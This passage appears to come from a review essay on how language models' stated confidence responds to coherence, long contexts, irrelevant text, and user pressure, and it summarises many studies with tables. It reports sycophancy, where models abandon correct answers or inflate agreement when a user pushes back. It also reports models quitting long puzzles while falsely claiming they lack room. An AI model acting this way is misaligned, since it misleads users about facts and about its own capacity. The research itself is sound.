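The result resembles the effect of a good story on a jury, but an explanation can persuade through its claims as well as its coherence. A judge that can't read a chart may reasonably give some weight to a description of it, since the describer has often seen something the judge missed. With an explanation, the open models, which have 2 to 32 billion parameters, correctly rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often on average. Four of the six commercial models dropped by 4 to 13 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more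 wrong answers with an explanation than without. An unrelated explanation neither fits the answer nor makes claims that support it, so that control can't show whether coherence or claims persuade the judges.

The story model also requires a juror to notice when a story contradicts itself. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 pairs of short stories. In one story of each pair, a detail conflicts with a later sentence, as when a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger, and in the other it doesn't. Six open models rated each story's coherence from 1 to 7.

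Most of the models barely distinguished the two versions in their ratings. Qwen2.5 7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the contradictory ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B had the largest gap, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61, and four of the six models had gaps of less than one point. Yet every model assigned the conflicting sentence a lower probability than the same sentence in the coherent story. A probe of the models' internal activity at that sentence also distinguished the versions with about 80% accuracy. This fits the separate-report account, since the models' probabilities and internal activity reflected a difference that their ratings mostly did not.

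Unlike human readers, the models were more sensitive to events that clashed with a setting, such as rain in a desert, than to behaviour that clashed with a character's habits. de Langis and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on general knowledge of the world than on what the story has established. That would be a serious weakness with a case file, where the important contradictions are often between two documents rather than with common knowledge. But these models are old and had at most 72 billion parameters, and current ones may do better. The ratings also measure how coherent the story is, not how likely it is to be true.

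### Similar answers with different causes

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o with earlier data on people taking quizzes. People tend to overestimate their scores on hard quizzes and underestimate them on easy ones. The models showed the same overall pattern, but their confidence varied less with difficulty. In one test, Claude 3 Sonnet answered expert-level physics questions ten at a time and then estimated its score. It got 24% right and had a calibration error of 65 percentage points.

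People tend to be too confident on hard questions and less so on easy ones. The usual explanation is that they have imperfect information about their own performance and pull their estimates toward an average. A model that tends to write about the same high number every time will show the same pattern. The models also stated more confidence when playing an "expert" than a "layman", although their accuracy was about the same. Their stated confidence was coherent with the role, which has no bearing on whether the answers are right.

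*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) finds a resemblance between people and models in social judgement. The researchers told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after being told that one of the two had recently performed surgery. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, so that the researchers could calculate what Bayes' rule required.

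Both models came close to the Bayesian answer, as people had in a study by Cao and colleagues (2019). The test was easy for the models because in at least 99% of trials they said that no nurses perform surgery. If no nurses do, whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, and Bayes' rule gives a probability of 100% whatever the starting estimate. We therefore learn little from this test about how the models would weigh weaker evidence.

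The order of the questions influenced the models more than it influenced people. Claude answered 100% in all 210 conversations when it estimated the surgery rates first, but its median answer was 95% when it estimated them last. The earlier estimates stayed in the conversation, so Claude could reason from them, and its confidence depended on what it had already written. This fits the self-conditioning account, although working out a relevant fact first can also be a good reason to be more confident.

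The "hypocrisy" came when the models judged another person who had reasoned the same way. People in the earlier study had called such a person sexist, unintelligent and immoral, although they had made similar estimates themselves. The models condemned the person even more strongly. People may do this because they want to appear fair-minded. A model could do it without that motive, because its training led it to disapprove of statements that sound like stereotypes. The result also goes against the simple picture that a model makes all its judgements fit together, since its own estimate conflicts with its opinion of someone who reasoned the same way.

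### An experiment with the facts held fixed

None of these studies varies a text's coherence while keeping its evidence the same and then asks a model how confident it is in a conclusion. Cai and colleagues add claims, de Langis and colleagues change a fact and ask about coherence, and Wu adds testimony and records verdicts. Such an experiment may exist, but we can't tell from these results whether coherence alone raises a model's stated confidence.

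A suitable experiment could present the same facts about the valve in three ways:

- as a numbered list, sorted by source
- as a story, in chronological order
- as a shuffled story, with the same sentences in continuous prose but in random order

Each sentence should include a date and make sense on its own, so that shuffling doesn't obscure when events happened. The story shouldn't add words such as "because" or "as a result", which make new causal claims. The prompt should also include the fact that a clerk chose the arrangement at random. Otherwise, a well-organized account could reasonably count as evidence of a careful investigator. Comparing the story with its shuffled version then tests the effect of coherence, and comparing the shuffled version with the list tests the effect of layout.

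Each arrangement needs a strong and a weak version of the evidence. The strong version could keep the maintenance log and the witness from the original valve example, which together raise confidence from 50% to 89%. In the weak version, the log entry would be equally common with and without a leak, so only the witness would count. Confidence should then end at 67%, which is 6 decibans lower. If the story raised confidence in the weak version from 67% to 75%, it would have added about 1.8 decibans, nearly a third of what the stronger log should add.

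When the file states these frequencies, a reasoning model may calculate the answer and ignore the arrangement. So half the cases should leave the frequencies out and vary the strength of the evidence through its description. For example, a log could record either a steady drip or a damp patch. The right probability would then be unknown, but it should still be the same in all three arrangements.

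In half of the cases, the evidence should point away from a leak. In those cases, a model swayed by coherence should give a leak a lower probability after the story than after the shuffled version, while a model that just writes higher numbers after tidy prose would give it a higher one. The strongest fact should also come early in some stories and late in others, and there should be many different shuffles, so that order effects aren't mistaken for effects of coherence.

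| Account | Strong compared with weak evidence | Story compared with shuffled story |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence account | 6 decibans apart in every arrangement | No difference |
| Confidence follows coherence | May be less than 6 decibans apart | Surer of whichever conclusion the story supports |
| Separate-report account | Little difference | Little difference, or higher numbers whatever the conclusion |

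To test self-conditioning, the experimenter could have the model write its own account before giving a probability. That account would probably be coherent however the facts were arranged, so the differences between the arrangements should shrink. If the model's own story adds to its confidence, confidence should rise in all three arrangements, and by more than it does after the model reads an equally long account from someone else.

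The experiment should also include people, some of whom can reread the file while others hear it once, as Pennington and Hastie's students did. Jurors need a story partly because they can't keep a hundred statements in mind, while a model has access to all of them. If rereading removes the effect in people, limited memory is probably an important cause. A similar effect in a model that has the whole file in its context would then need a different explanation, such as a pattern learned from training text in which coherent accounts are usually true.

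## What longer contexts do to accuracy and confidence

A context can grow because someone adds relevant documents, because irrelevant text accumulates, or because the model has been reading, writing or arguing for a long time. People call all three "long context", but only new evidence should change the model's confidence.

### Missing and diluted evidence

Removing a document can test whether a model's confidence depends on it. Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, gave GPT-4o mini one question about each of 400 short passages. The model saw the whole passage, the first half, the first 30%, the first 10% or none of it. At each level it answered ten times in one to three words. Its confidence was the share of the ten samples that gave the most common answer, which measures agreement between samples rather than stated confidence.

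In a subset of 148 questions, accuracy fell to 0.05 without the passage, but confidence, measured as the share of samples that agreed on an answer, was still 0.52.

The contrast is partly a result of how the questions were selected. For a question to enter the subset, accuracy on it had to fall by at least 60 percentage points without the passage, and all ten samples had to agree when the model saw the full passage. Confidence therefore started at 1.00. Without the passage it fell by almost half, which was the right direction but only about half as far as accuracy fell. This measure of confidence also can't fall very low. If a model guesses evenly among five plausible answers, the most common one will still make up at least 20% of the samples, and usually more.

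Van Buuren recommends entropy instead, which measures how widely the samples are spread:

H = −sum over answers of (share of samples) × log(share of samples)

Suppose five of ten sampled answers are Paris. The entropy, H, is 0.69 if the other five are all Rome and 1.50 if they are five different cities, but confidence is 0.5 in both cases. With half the passage visible, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy in the full set of questions, and confidence explained 19%. That advantage is modest, and users can't read entropy as the chance of being right, because it isn't a probability.

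Neither measure helps when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, as it did without the passage on 41 of the 400 questions. For example, one question asked what AFC stands for, and the passage was about American football. Without the passage, the model consistently answered "Asian Football Confederation". That is a reasonable answer to the question on its own, so part of the apparent overconfidence comes from removing the context that showed which AFC was meant.

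A long file usually contains the evidence, but surrounded by other documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured how this affects accuracy, using 172 billion tokens of tests on 35 open models. The documents came from a database of invented facts, so a program could check every answer. Some questions were about things that appeared nowhere in the documents, and any specific answer to these counted as a fabrication.

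The table shows five of the models, each at its best sampling setting. Not every model could handle 200,000 tokens (roughly 150,000 words).

| Model | Accuracy at 32,000 tokens | At 128,000 | At 200,000 | Fabrication at 32,000 | At 128,000 | At 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97% | 87% | | 1% | 3% | |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95% | 90% | | 6% | 8% | |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94% | 88% | 83% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
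| GLM 4.6 | 93% | 86% | 38% | 7% | 14% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 38% | | 42% | 54% | |

Accuracy fell in 25 of the 26 models that Roig tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and the median change was a drop of 10.4 percentage points. Fabrication rose in 19 of them. Accuracy fell most on questions that required combining several documents. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, one large Qwen3 model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% on these questions, but only from 93% to 82% on questions about a single document.

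Roig did not ask the models how confident they were, so these results can't show overconfidence. A model could have invented an answer but given it only a 10% chance of being right, which would have warned the reader. The results do show that, to stay as well calibrated as before, Qwen3 Next would need to lower its average confidence by about 11 points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, and GLM 4.6 by about 56. GLM 4.6 still did well at 128,000 tokens, so a calibration test on short files would not have revealed its collapse in accuracy.

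### Irrelevant text

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before mathematics problems and labelled the plays as old data. The models easily identified the plays as irrelevant, but they reasoned for less time and got more problems wrong. The table shows results on 400 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | With Shakespeare | Accuracy, problem alone | With Shakespeare |
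|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | 74.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23,090 | 19,879 | 82.8% | 80.3% |

Replacing Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs made little difference in the two models tested this way. In a closer look at two models, most of the lost accuracy was on medium and hard problems.

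The models mainly did less checking. On an easier set of 500 problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after 12% fewer tokens than usual, but the reasoning after that point shrank by 36%. Rodionov and colleagues tested whether the added text caused this directly. They took nearly finished reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens and let the model continue with or without the irrelevant text in its context. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 46% of cases with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text and in 21% without. Words that often signal reconsideration, such as "wait" and "alternatively", became less common.

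They measured stated confidence the same way, interrupting the reasoning at the same point and having Qwen3-32B rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning was identical each time, and only the text before the problem differed. The model nearly always chose one of the top two steps, so the table shows how often it chose "almost certain".

| Reasoning written with | No added text | 128 tokens | 16,000 tokens | An unrelated exchange |
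|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Long irrelevant text | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| An unrelated exchange | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

This breaks the requirement that irrelevant text should not change confidence, but the change in probability is small. The top two grades stand for 80–90% and 90–100%. If each grade is counted as the midpoint of its range, the largest shift in the table raises average confidence from about 89% to 93%. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 99, the model mostly answered 98 or 99. The added text made 99 more common, but raised the average by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The effect also appeared halfway through the reasoning, so it doesn't depend on the model having almost finished.

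The table shows that, without added text, Qwen3-32B was 21 points less likely to be "almost certain" of reasoning it had written under distraction than of reasoning it had written with the problem alone. With 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text added, the gap shrank to 5 points. If the distracted reasoning was weaker, the added text made the model's stated confidence reflect that less. Part of the narrowing comes from the scale, which leaves little room above 90%.

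The placebo turns in the guessing games had no consistent effect on confidence, but each was a single short exchange. Here the added text was far longer and came in the middle of the model's reasoning. The model also became more likely to stop, so more changed than its stated confidence. This fits Kumaran's view that stated confidence reflects readiness to commit to an answer, but not the self-conditioning account, since the model's own words stayed the same.

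Rodionov and colleagues measured stated confidence only in Qwen3-32B, and they measured the drop in accuracy on Olympiad problems in other models. So it is likely, but not yet shown, that a single model becomes both more confident and less accurate on the same problems.

Making a model reason for longer doesn't fully solve the problem. When the researchers told Gemma 4 to check everything again, it reached 68.3% accuracy with Shakespeare's plays still in the context and 71.8% after they removed the plays, close to its usual 72.7%. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model on examples padded with irrelevant text. Its reasoning returned to nearly its normal length, but irrelevant text in the context still lowered its accuracy from 96.1% to 93.8%.

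### How confidence fares as an answer gets longer

A model's own answer can also take up much of its context. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks with long answers that a program can check piece by piece, such as multiplying large matrices or listing every animal in a passage. The models were more accurate early in an answer than late. If their confidence had stayed the same throughout, they would have been more overconfident at the end than at the beginning.

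Errors also clustered. When 15% of the earlier pieces of an answer were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. Hard problems could cause errors throughout an answer, so the researchers edited the models' answers to test whether earlier errors affected later ones. The task was to replace each letter in a DNA string with its partner (A pairs with T, C with G). Each correct letter depends only on the input, so an earlier mistake shouldn't affect the next letter. But adding mistakes earlier in the answer made the next letter less accurate, and correcting mistakes made it somewhat more accurate.

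This looks like self-conditioning, but a model given many wrong letters could also infer that the task follows some other rule, much as it learns a task from examples. The length of the answer separately reduced accuracy, with about 95% of that loss occurring within the first 67 letters.

Confidence was a poor guide to where these errors were within an answer. For individual pieces of an answer, many models' confidence had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.70, often little better than chance. Confidence worked better for whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix. Amit and colleagues also found that token-based confidence was consistently better calibrated than stated confidence and better at ranking.

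Reasoning raised accuracy by 78% and cut calibration error by 61% relative to the same models without it, but it lowered AUROC by 23%. Calibration improved because the models were right more often. One possible reason for the lower AUROC is that reasoning corrects the mistakes that are easiest to spot and leaves the ones the model can't recognize. Another is that the model has already settled on an answer before writing it out, so it gives every token a probability near 1. However, reasoning raised the AUROC of Qwen3's stated probabilities in EDB-Bio.

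Long tasks can also make a model doubt that it can finish. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour, informally called context anxiety. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks between pegs. The largest version had twelve disks and needed 4,095 moves. Some models gave up and claimed that they would run out of room, although the answers would have fitted within their limits. Giving up in this way accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures, 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

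When models made such claims, they overestimated the tokens they had used by about 24%; otherwise they underestimated them by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues argue that overestimating leads models to give up, but they asked for the estimates only after the models had finished, so it is unclear which caused which. A model may also have a correct method for solving the puzzle but predict that it will run out of room, so a user would need to ask separately how confident it is in its solution and in its ability to finish.

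### What long reading and argument do to a model's views

Models can also change their views over a long session. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded models' positions, had the models do an activity, and then asked the same questions again. Two of the activities, a debate with another model and ten rounds of one-sided persuasion, were deliberate attempts to change a model's position. These covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests where models disagreed about whether it was safe to help.

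In the other two activities, which were incidental, a model either read up to 80,000 words by political writers or did its own web research on political topics and figures. It then answered 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control and abortion. No training took place, and the texts were only in the model's context.

The researchers measured actions as well as stated beliefs. For example, a model might say whether it supports veganism and then have to choose a restaurant. Another model judged which position each action implied. The table shows the percentage of answers and actions that changed.

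| Model | Debate: belief | Debate: action | Reading: belief | Reading: action | Research: belief | Research: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | | | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
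| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |

Debate changed more answers than reading did, but the two used different questions, so debate may not explain the whole gap. Research affected stated beliefs less than reading did, probably because the research program kept short excerpts and summaries rather than whole books.

Stated beliefs did not reliably predict actions. After doing research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its answers but 9.9% of its actions. In the persuasion experiments, stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Asking the model only for its opinion would have missed some of these changes. However, actions may also vary more between attempts, and the model that judged them may have added errors.

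These percentages count changes in either direction, and some answers would have changed if someone had just asked the question twice. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers after reading, but its answers moved a net 2.2 points toward conservatism after conservative texts and 15.2 points toward progressivism after progressive ones. In most of the models, the net movement was toward the politics of the text, so the effect is real but smaller than the headline figures.

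### Telling learning from drift

A person can be right to change their mind after reading a good book. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Jiayi Geng asks which of a model's beliefs should change with experience and which should stay fixed, and leaves the question open. Changes in factual beliefs can be judged clearly by whether the model's probabilities move closer to the truth. Changes in support for gun control can't be judged this way, but that support rests partly on factual beliefs, such as whether a particular law reduces deaths. An experimenter could ask the model for probabilities on those as well.

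GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers when the persuader used facts and 64.4% when it cited high-status supporters. For gpt-oss-120b, both figures were 24.4%. A reader who weighed evidence should usually respond much more to facts than to status, as Claude Sonnet 4 did (27.2% compared with 15.1%). These comparisons are only suggestive, though, because the persuader may have included arguments in every approach.

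Geng and colleagues also tested whether specific passages caused the shift, by replacing between 10 and 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question with a placeholder. On ten questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full conservative texts and between 83% and 90% after reading the edited ones. The researchers conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than its information on the topic. But an 80,000-word book has thousands of sentences, so removing 200 leaves most of its argument in place. Grok 4 also changed 77% of its answers after reading only the ten most relevant sentences, which suggests that much of the effect doesn't require a long text.

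The martingale property suggests a better test. One of the texts in the experiment is *The Conservative Mind*, and a reader can guess from the title which side it will take. So an experimenter could give the model a book's title and author, ask for its view, and then give it the book. Some books' arguments will be stronger than expected and others weaker, but over many books, the model's average movement toward the author's side after reading should be zero. If models still move toward the author's side on average, they are treating the fact that a book argues for a claim as evidence that the claim is true.

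An experimenter could also give a model two opposing books in both orders and check whether its final views are the same. Another test would be to ask about subjects that neither book covers, where the model's views shouldn't change.

### How long the tests were

Most of the experiments on stated confidence gave the model a few turns or a few pages of text. Rodionov and colleagues used longer contexts, but they measured stated confidence with at most 16,000 tokens (about 12,000 words) of added text, a quarter of the length they used for their main results on reasoning and accuracy. Roig tested contexts of up to 200,000 tokens but did not measure confidence. Geng and colleagues had models read whole books, but recorded the models' positions rather than the probability they assigned to a conclusion.

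Roig's documents would suit a longer test because a program can already supply the right answer to every question. A researcher would only need to ask the model for a probability with each answer and repeat the test at several file lengths. Comparing a version padded with irrelevant documents to one with more documents that support the answer would show whether confidence responds to the length of the file or to the evidence in it.

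## How a user's opinion and pressure change confidence

Suppose a user gives a model the file on the chemical spill and adds, "I think it was the valve." If users say this in 60% of cases with a valve leak and 40% of cases without one, the remark has a Bayes factor of 1.5, and a model that was 50% confident in a leak should move to 60%. If the user is the technician who took the valve apart, the factor might be 9, and the model should move to 90%. So a model that moves toward a user's opinion may be treating it as evidence. Sycophancy means moving further toward the user's view than that evidence justifies, so to demonstrate it, a researcher needs to estimate how strong the evidence is.

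### The same opinion from a stranger and from the user

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, compare the effect of a user's opinion with that of a third party's. They ask a model for a probability in three versions of a prompt. The first contains only the evidence, the second adds that a person with a common first name believes the outcome will happen, and the third replaces the name with "I". The change from the first version to the second measures how much a third party's opinion shifts the model's probability, and the change from the second to the third measures how much further it shifts because the opinion is the user's.

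The questions have no certain answer. The models read part of a negotiation or an argument and predicted how it would end. They also judged whether an action in a short story was moral and whether some behaviour would be acceptable in a given country. They stated their probabilities as percentages. The table shows the average shifts in decibans, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms.

| Model | Shift for a stranger's opinion | Further shift for the user's |
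|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.2 | +5.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.3 | +2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | +1.1 | +1.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.4 | +0.3 |

All six models shifted their confidence further toward an opinion when it came from the user than when it came from a stranger, but the size of the difference varied greatly. From a starting confidence of 50%, the extra shift alone would bring Llama 1B to 76% and Claude Haiku 4.5 to less than 52%. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when the opinion came from a stranger, so a test without the stranger would have greatly overstated its sycophancy.

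The comparison assumes that a user's opinion is no better evidence than a stranger's. That is doubtful when users ask about their own work or negotiations, so the comparison may overstate sycophancy in those cases. Atwell and colleagues also expect that mentioning a single outside opinion hints at what the user thinks. If so, the results for a stranger's opinion already include some sycophancy, and the comparison misses that part.

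Their second measure compares the stated probability with what Bayes' rule requires given the model's other answers. The model separately states how probable the outcome X is without the evidence E, and how probable the evidence is with and without the outcome. The consistent figure is then:

P*(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) / [P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × (1 − P(X))]

Suppose a model estimates that an outcome has a 50% probability before it sees the evidence, and that the evidence has a probability of 60% if the outcome happens and 30% if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives a P* of 67%. If the model states 75% before the user gives an opinion and 85% afterward, its error grows from 8 to 18 percentage points.

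The formula leaves out the user's opinion, so a model that adjusted by exactly the right amount for a well-informed user would still count as making an error. The opinion changed the average error little. The error rose from 0.269 to 0.273 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and fell from 0.197 to 0.184 in GPT-4o mini. The largest rise was in Llama 1B, from 0.307 to 0.366. The models' probabilities were already inconsistent by 20 to 45 points before the user gave an opinion.

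Atwell and colleagues also found that sycophancy increased the error when a model's probability was already too high, and usually reduced it when the probability was too low. This is mostly because they counted only cases where the user's opinion raised the probability, and raising a probability that is already too high always increases the error.

The researchers then trained Llama 1B to give the same probability in all three versions of the prompt, using its own most consistent answers. The further shift for the user fell from 5.1 to 0.5 decibans, but the shift for a stranger rose from about zero to 2.9. The model had learned to treat the two sources more alike rather than to disregard opinions. When the researchers took five probabilities per question instead of one, the total shift rose from 2.2 to 3.4 decibans after this training. A second method, which trained the model to prefer the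 more consistent of two answers, reduced the total shift with either one probability or five.

### Agreement as ordinary updating

Shapira and colleagues argue that the focus on the user is misplaced, because models revise their answers in response to claims from many sources. They tested four commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions the models had already answered correctly. To each question they added a claim that a tempting wrong option was right, and varied who made the claim.

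An expert, a reference work or several agreeing sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate in the past. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually went with the source. The user still had more influence than a neutral third party, which *BASIL* also found, but Shapira and colleagues see this extra influence as a small part of a general response to information in the context.

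They also tested whether models agree with users to please them. One prompt said that the user would see the answer, and the other said that only a private grader would. The user's mistaken belief had about the same effect under both prompts. This is evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to their audience. Training for approval could still have caused the agreement, because a model could have learned to agree out of habit, whoever sees the answer. Both prompts also said that only factual correctness counted, which may have reduced any attempt to please.

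Making models less sycophantic may also make them less willing to accept good corrections. In this test, the model had first answered half of the questions incorrectly, and for those the added claim gave the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and a credible source's claim 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it also distinguished less between the two sources, with a gap of 6 points compared with 20 for Sonnet.

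A model that is more confident in its first answers will resist both users and credible sources more, so comparing models can't settle whether deference to one is linked to deference to the other. Comparing the same model with and without an instruction not to defer to the user is more informative. Such instructions also made models less likely to follow credible sources, although they mentioned only the user. Across the commercial models, the reductions in deference to users and to credible sources had a correlation of 0.87.

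Shapira and colleagues found a similar link inside two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They identified the 1,000 weights (numbers a model learns in training) that contributed most to giving in to users, and set them to zero. The models then gave in less often and performed about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools. When the researchers selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third matched the original set. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave a 70% to 85% match, so the two behaviours seem to share only part of their mechanism.

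Most of these results concern changed answers, not stated confidence, but they still affect how one should test confidence. As with placebo turns, a model whose stated probability never moves would pass a test that includes only unfounded pressure, so a good test also includes users and sources who deserve to be believed.

### How persuasion affects calibration

A user who repeats an opinion adds little evidence, because both statements come from the same source. Persistence may add some, since a user who still disagrees after hearing the counterarguments may know something relevant. But when an experimenter sends objections regardless of the model's answer, the objections are not evidence about whether the answer is correct, and confidence that follows the evidence should stay calibrated.

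In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three open models by following each answer to a factual question with a persuasive message picked at random from a set. They measured ECE@T, the expected calibration error computed only from answers at turn T. This would show the damage from one persuasive message, which an average over the whole conversation could hide.

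Their token-based confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, its confidence is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. The table shows the calibration error on trivia questions before and after the first persuasive message. MTCal is a calibrator the group trained.

| Model | Token-based | Stated | MTCal |
|---|---|---|---|
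| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 → 0.26 | 0.22 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.24 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.58 | 0.08 → 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.10 → 0.15 | 0.26 → 0.31 | 0.08 → 0.09 |

Across three sets of questions, stated confidence became less well calibrated in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. The exception was Gemma on one set, where the calibration error was already 0.48. The group traced the change in Llama's token-based confidence to overconfidence. Many more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and confidence did not fall to match.

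Llama's token-based confidence sometimes rose after the persuasive message even when the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Such switches made up an average of 23.7% of the conversations in which confidence rose. One possible reason is that token-based confidence measures how predictable the words are. A word that has just appeared in the conversation is easy to predict, so a model that repeats an answer from the context can give it a high probability whether or not the answer is true.

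Later turns are harder to interpret because the group ended each conversation once the model abandoned its first answer. Only conversations in which the model had kept that answer reached a third or fourth turn, so the second and fourth turns cover different sets of questions.

MTCal is a small network that takes the language model's internal activity as input and outputs a confidence figure, leaving the language model unchanged. Zhang and colleagues sort the answers at each turn into groups by token-based confidence and calculate each group's accuracy. They then train MTCal to minimize the squared difference between its figure for an answer and the accuracy of that answer's group. If only 40% of the highly confident second-turn answers are right, MTCal learns to give those answers a confidence of about 40%.

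MTCal's calibration error stayed below 0.10 at the first two turns for every model and question set. Its performance also dropped little when it was trained on trivia and tested on the other two sets, though the kind of persuasion stayed the same. Its gains in Brier score were smaller. On trivia with Llama, MTCal scored 0.200, compared with 0.222 for token-based confidence and 0.278 for stated confidence. On science questions with Gemma, stated confidence did better than MTCal (0.107 compared with 0.122). MTCal can reach a low calibration error partly by learning how often answers are wrong after persuasion, without identifying which ones are wrong.

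The group also developed ConfChat, a method that uses the calibrated confidence to choose what the model writes. It combines candidate words from the first and current turns and favours those to which MTCal gives high confidence. ConfChat kept Llama's accuracy fairly stable under persuasion and raised it by 1.3 percentage points at the first turn.

### Which part of the user's message matters

A persuasive message usually both rejects the model's answer and offers another. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tests the two separately. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5 7B first answered 200 trivia questions, getting 119 right and 81 wrong. In the second message, the user asked again, agreed, disagreed or named an answer. The table shows how the answers changed and the average change in three confidence signals, in percentage points. Tran gives no figures for the blank cells.

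| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) | Stated confidence | Token-based confidence | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | −10 | +14 | +1 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 | −10 | +14 | 0 |
| Says the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 | −16 | | |
| Names the right answer | 57 | 10 | −8 | | |
| Rejects the answer and names the right one | 65 | 15 | −15 | +9 | 0 |
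| Names a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | −14 | | |
| Rejects the answer and names a wrong one | 0 | 30 | −17 | +2 | −26 |

Qwen accepted a wrong answer from the user almost as readily as a right one. It adopted the right answer in 70% of the cases where it had been wrong, and gave up its own right answer in 65% of cases when the user suggested a wrong one. When the user objected without offering an alternative, it still gave up 60% of its right answers. Such an objection should lower a model's confidence, but it usually shouldn't change an answer the model has good reasons for. Kumaran and colleagues similarly found that models give too much weight to opposing advice.

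Naming an answer had a similar effect in other models. Naming the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did, in every full-size combination of model and question set that Tran kept.

The confidence measures did not follow the evidence or move together. When the user agreed with Qwen's answer, its stated confidence fell by 10 points, just as it did when the user asked again, although agreement should raise confidence slightly if it counts as evidence at all. Stated confidence also fell when the user supplied the right answer, even though accuracy rose from 60% to 85%. Token-based confidence rose in all four conditions where Tran measured it. P(True) changed only when the user rejected the answer and named a wrong one, and it fell most when Qwen switched to a wrong answer.

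The fall in stated confidence is specific to this model. Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four of the main messages, and that of two other sizes of Qwen2.5 rose slightly when the user agreed. Tran predicted in advance that Qwen's stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but reports that the prediction failed. Most of the other results are exploratory.

On trivia questions, the calibration error of Qwen's stated confidence also changed in opposite directions after persuasion, falling from 0.50 to 0.38 in Tran's experiment but rising from 0.44 to 0.58 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the same model. Tran doesn't count the fall as better calibration, because Qwen's average stated confidence stayed about 30 points below its accuracy. Before persuasion, its confidence averaged 28% and its accuracy was 59%; afterward, they were 10% and 44%. Neither experiment's result by itself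 shows whether the model responded sensibly to the user.

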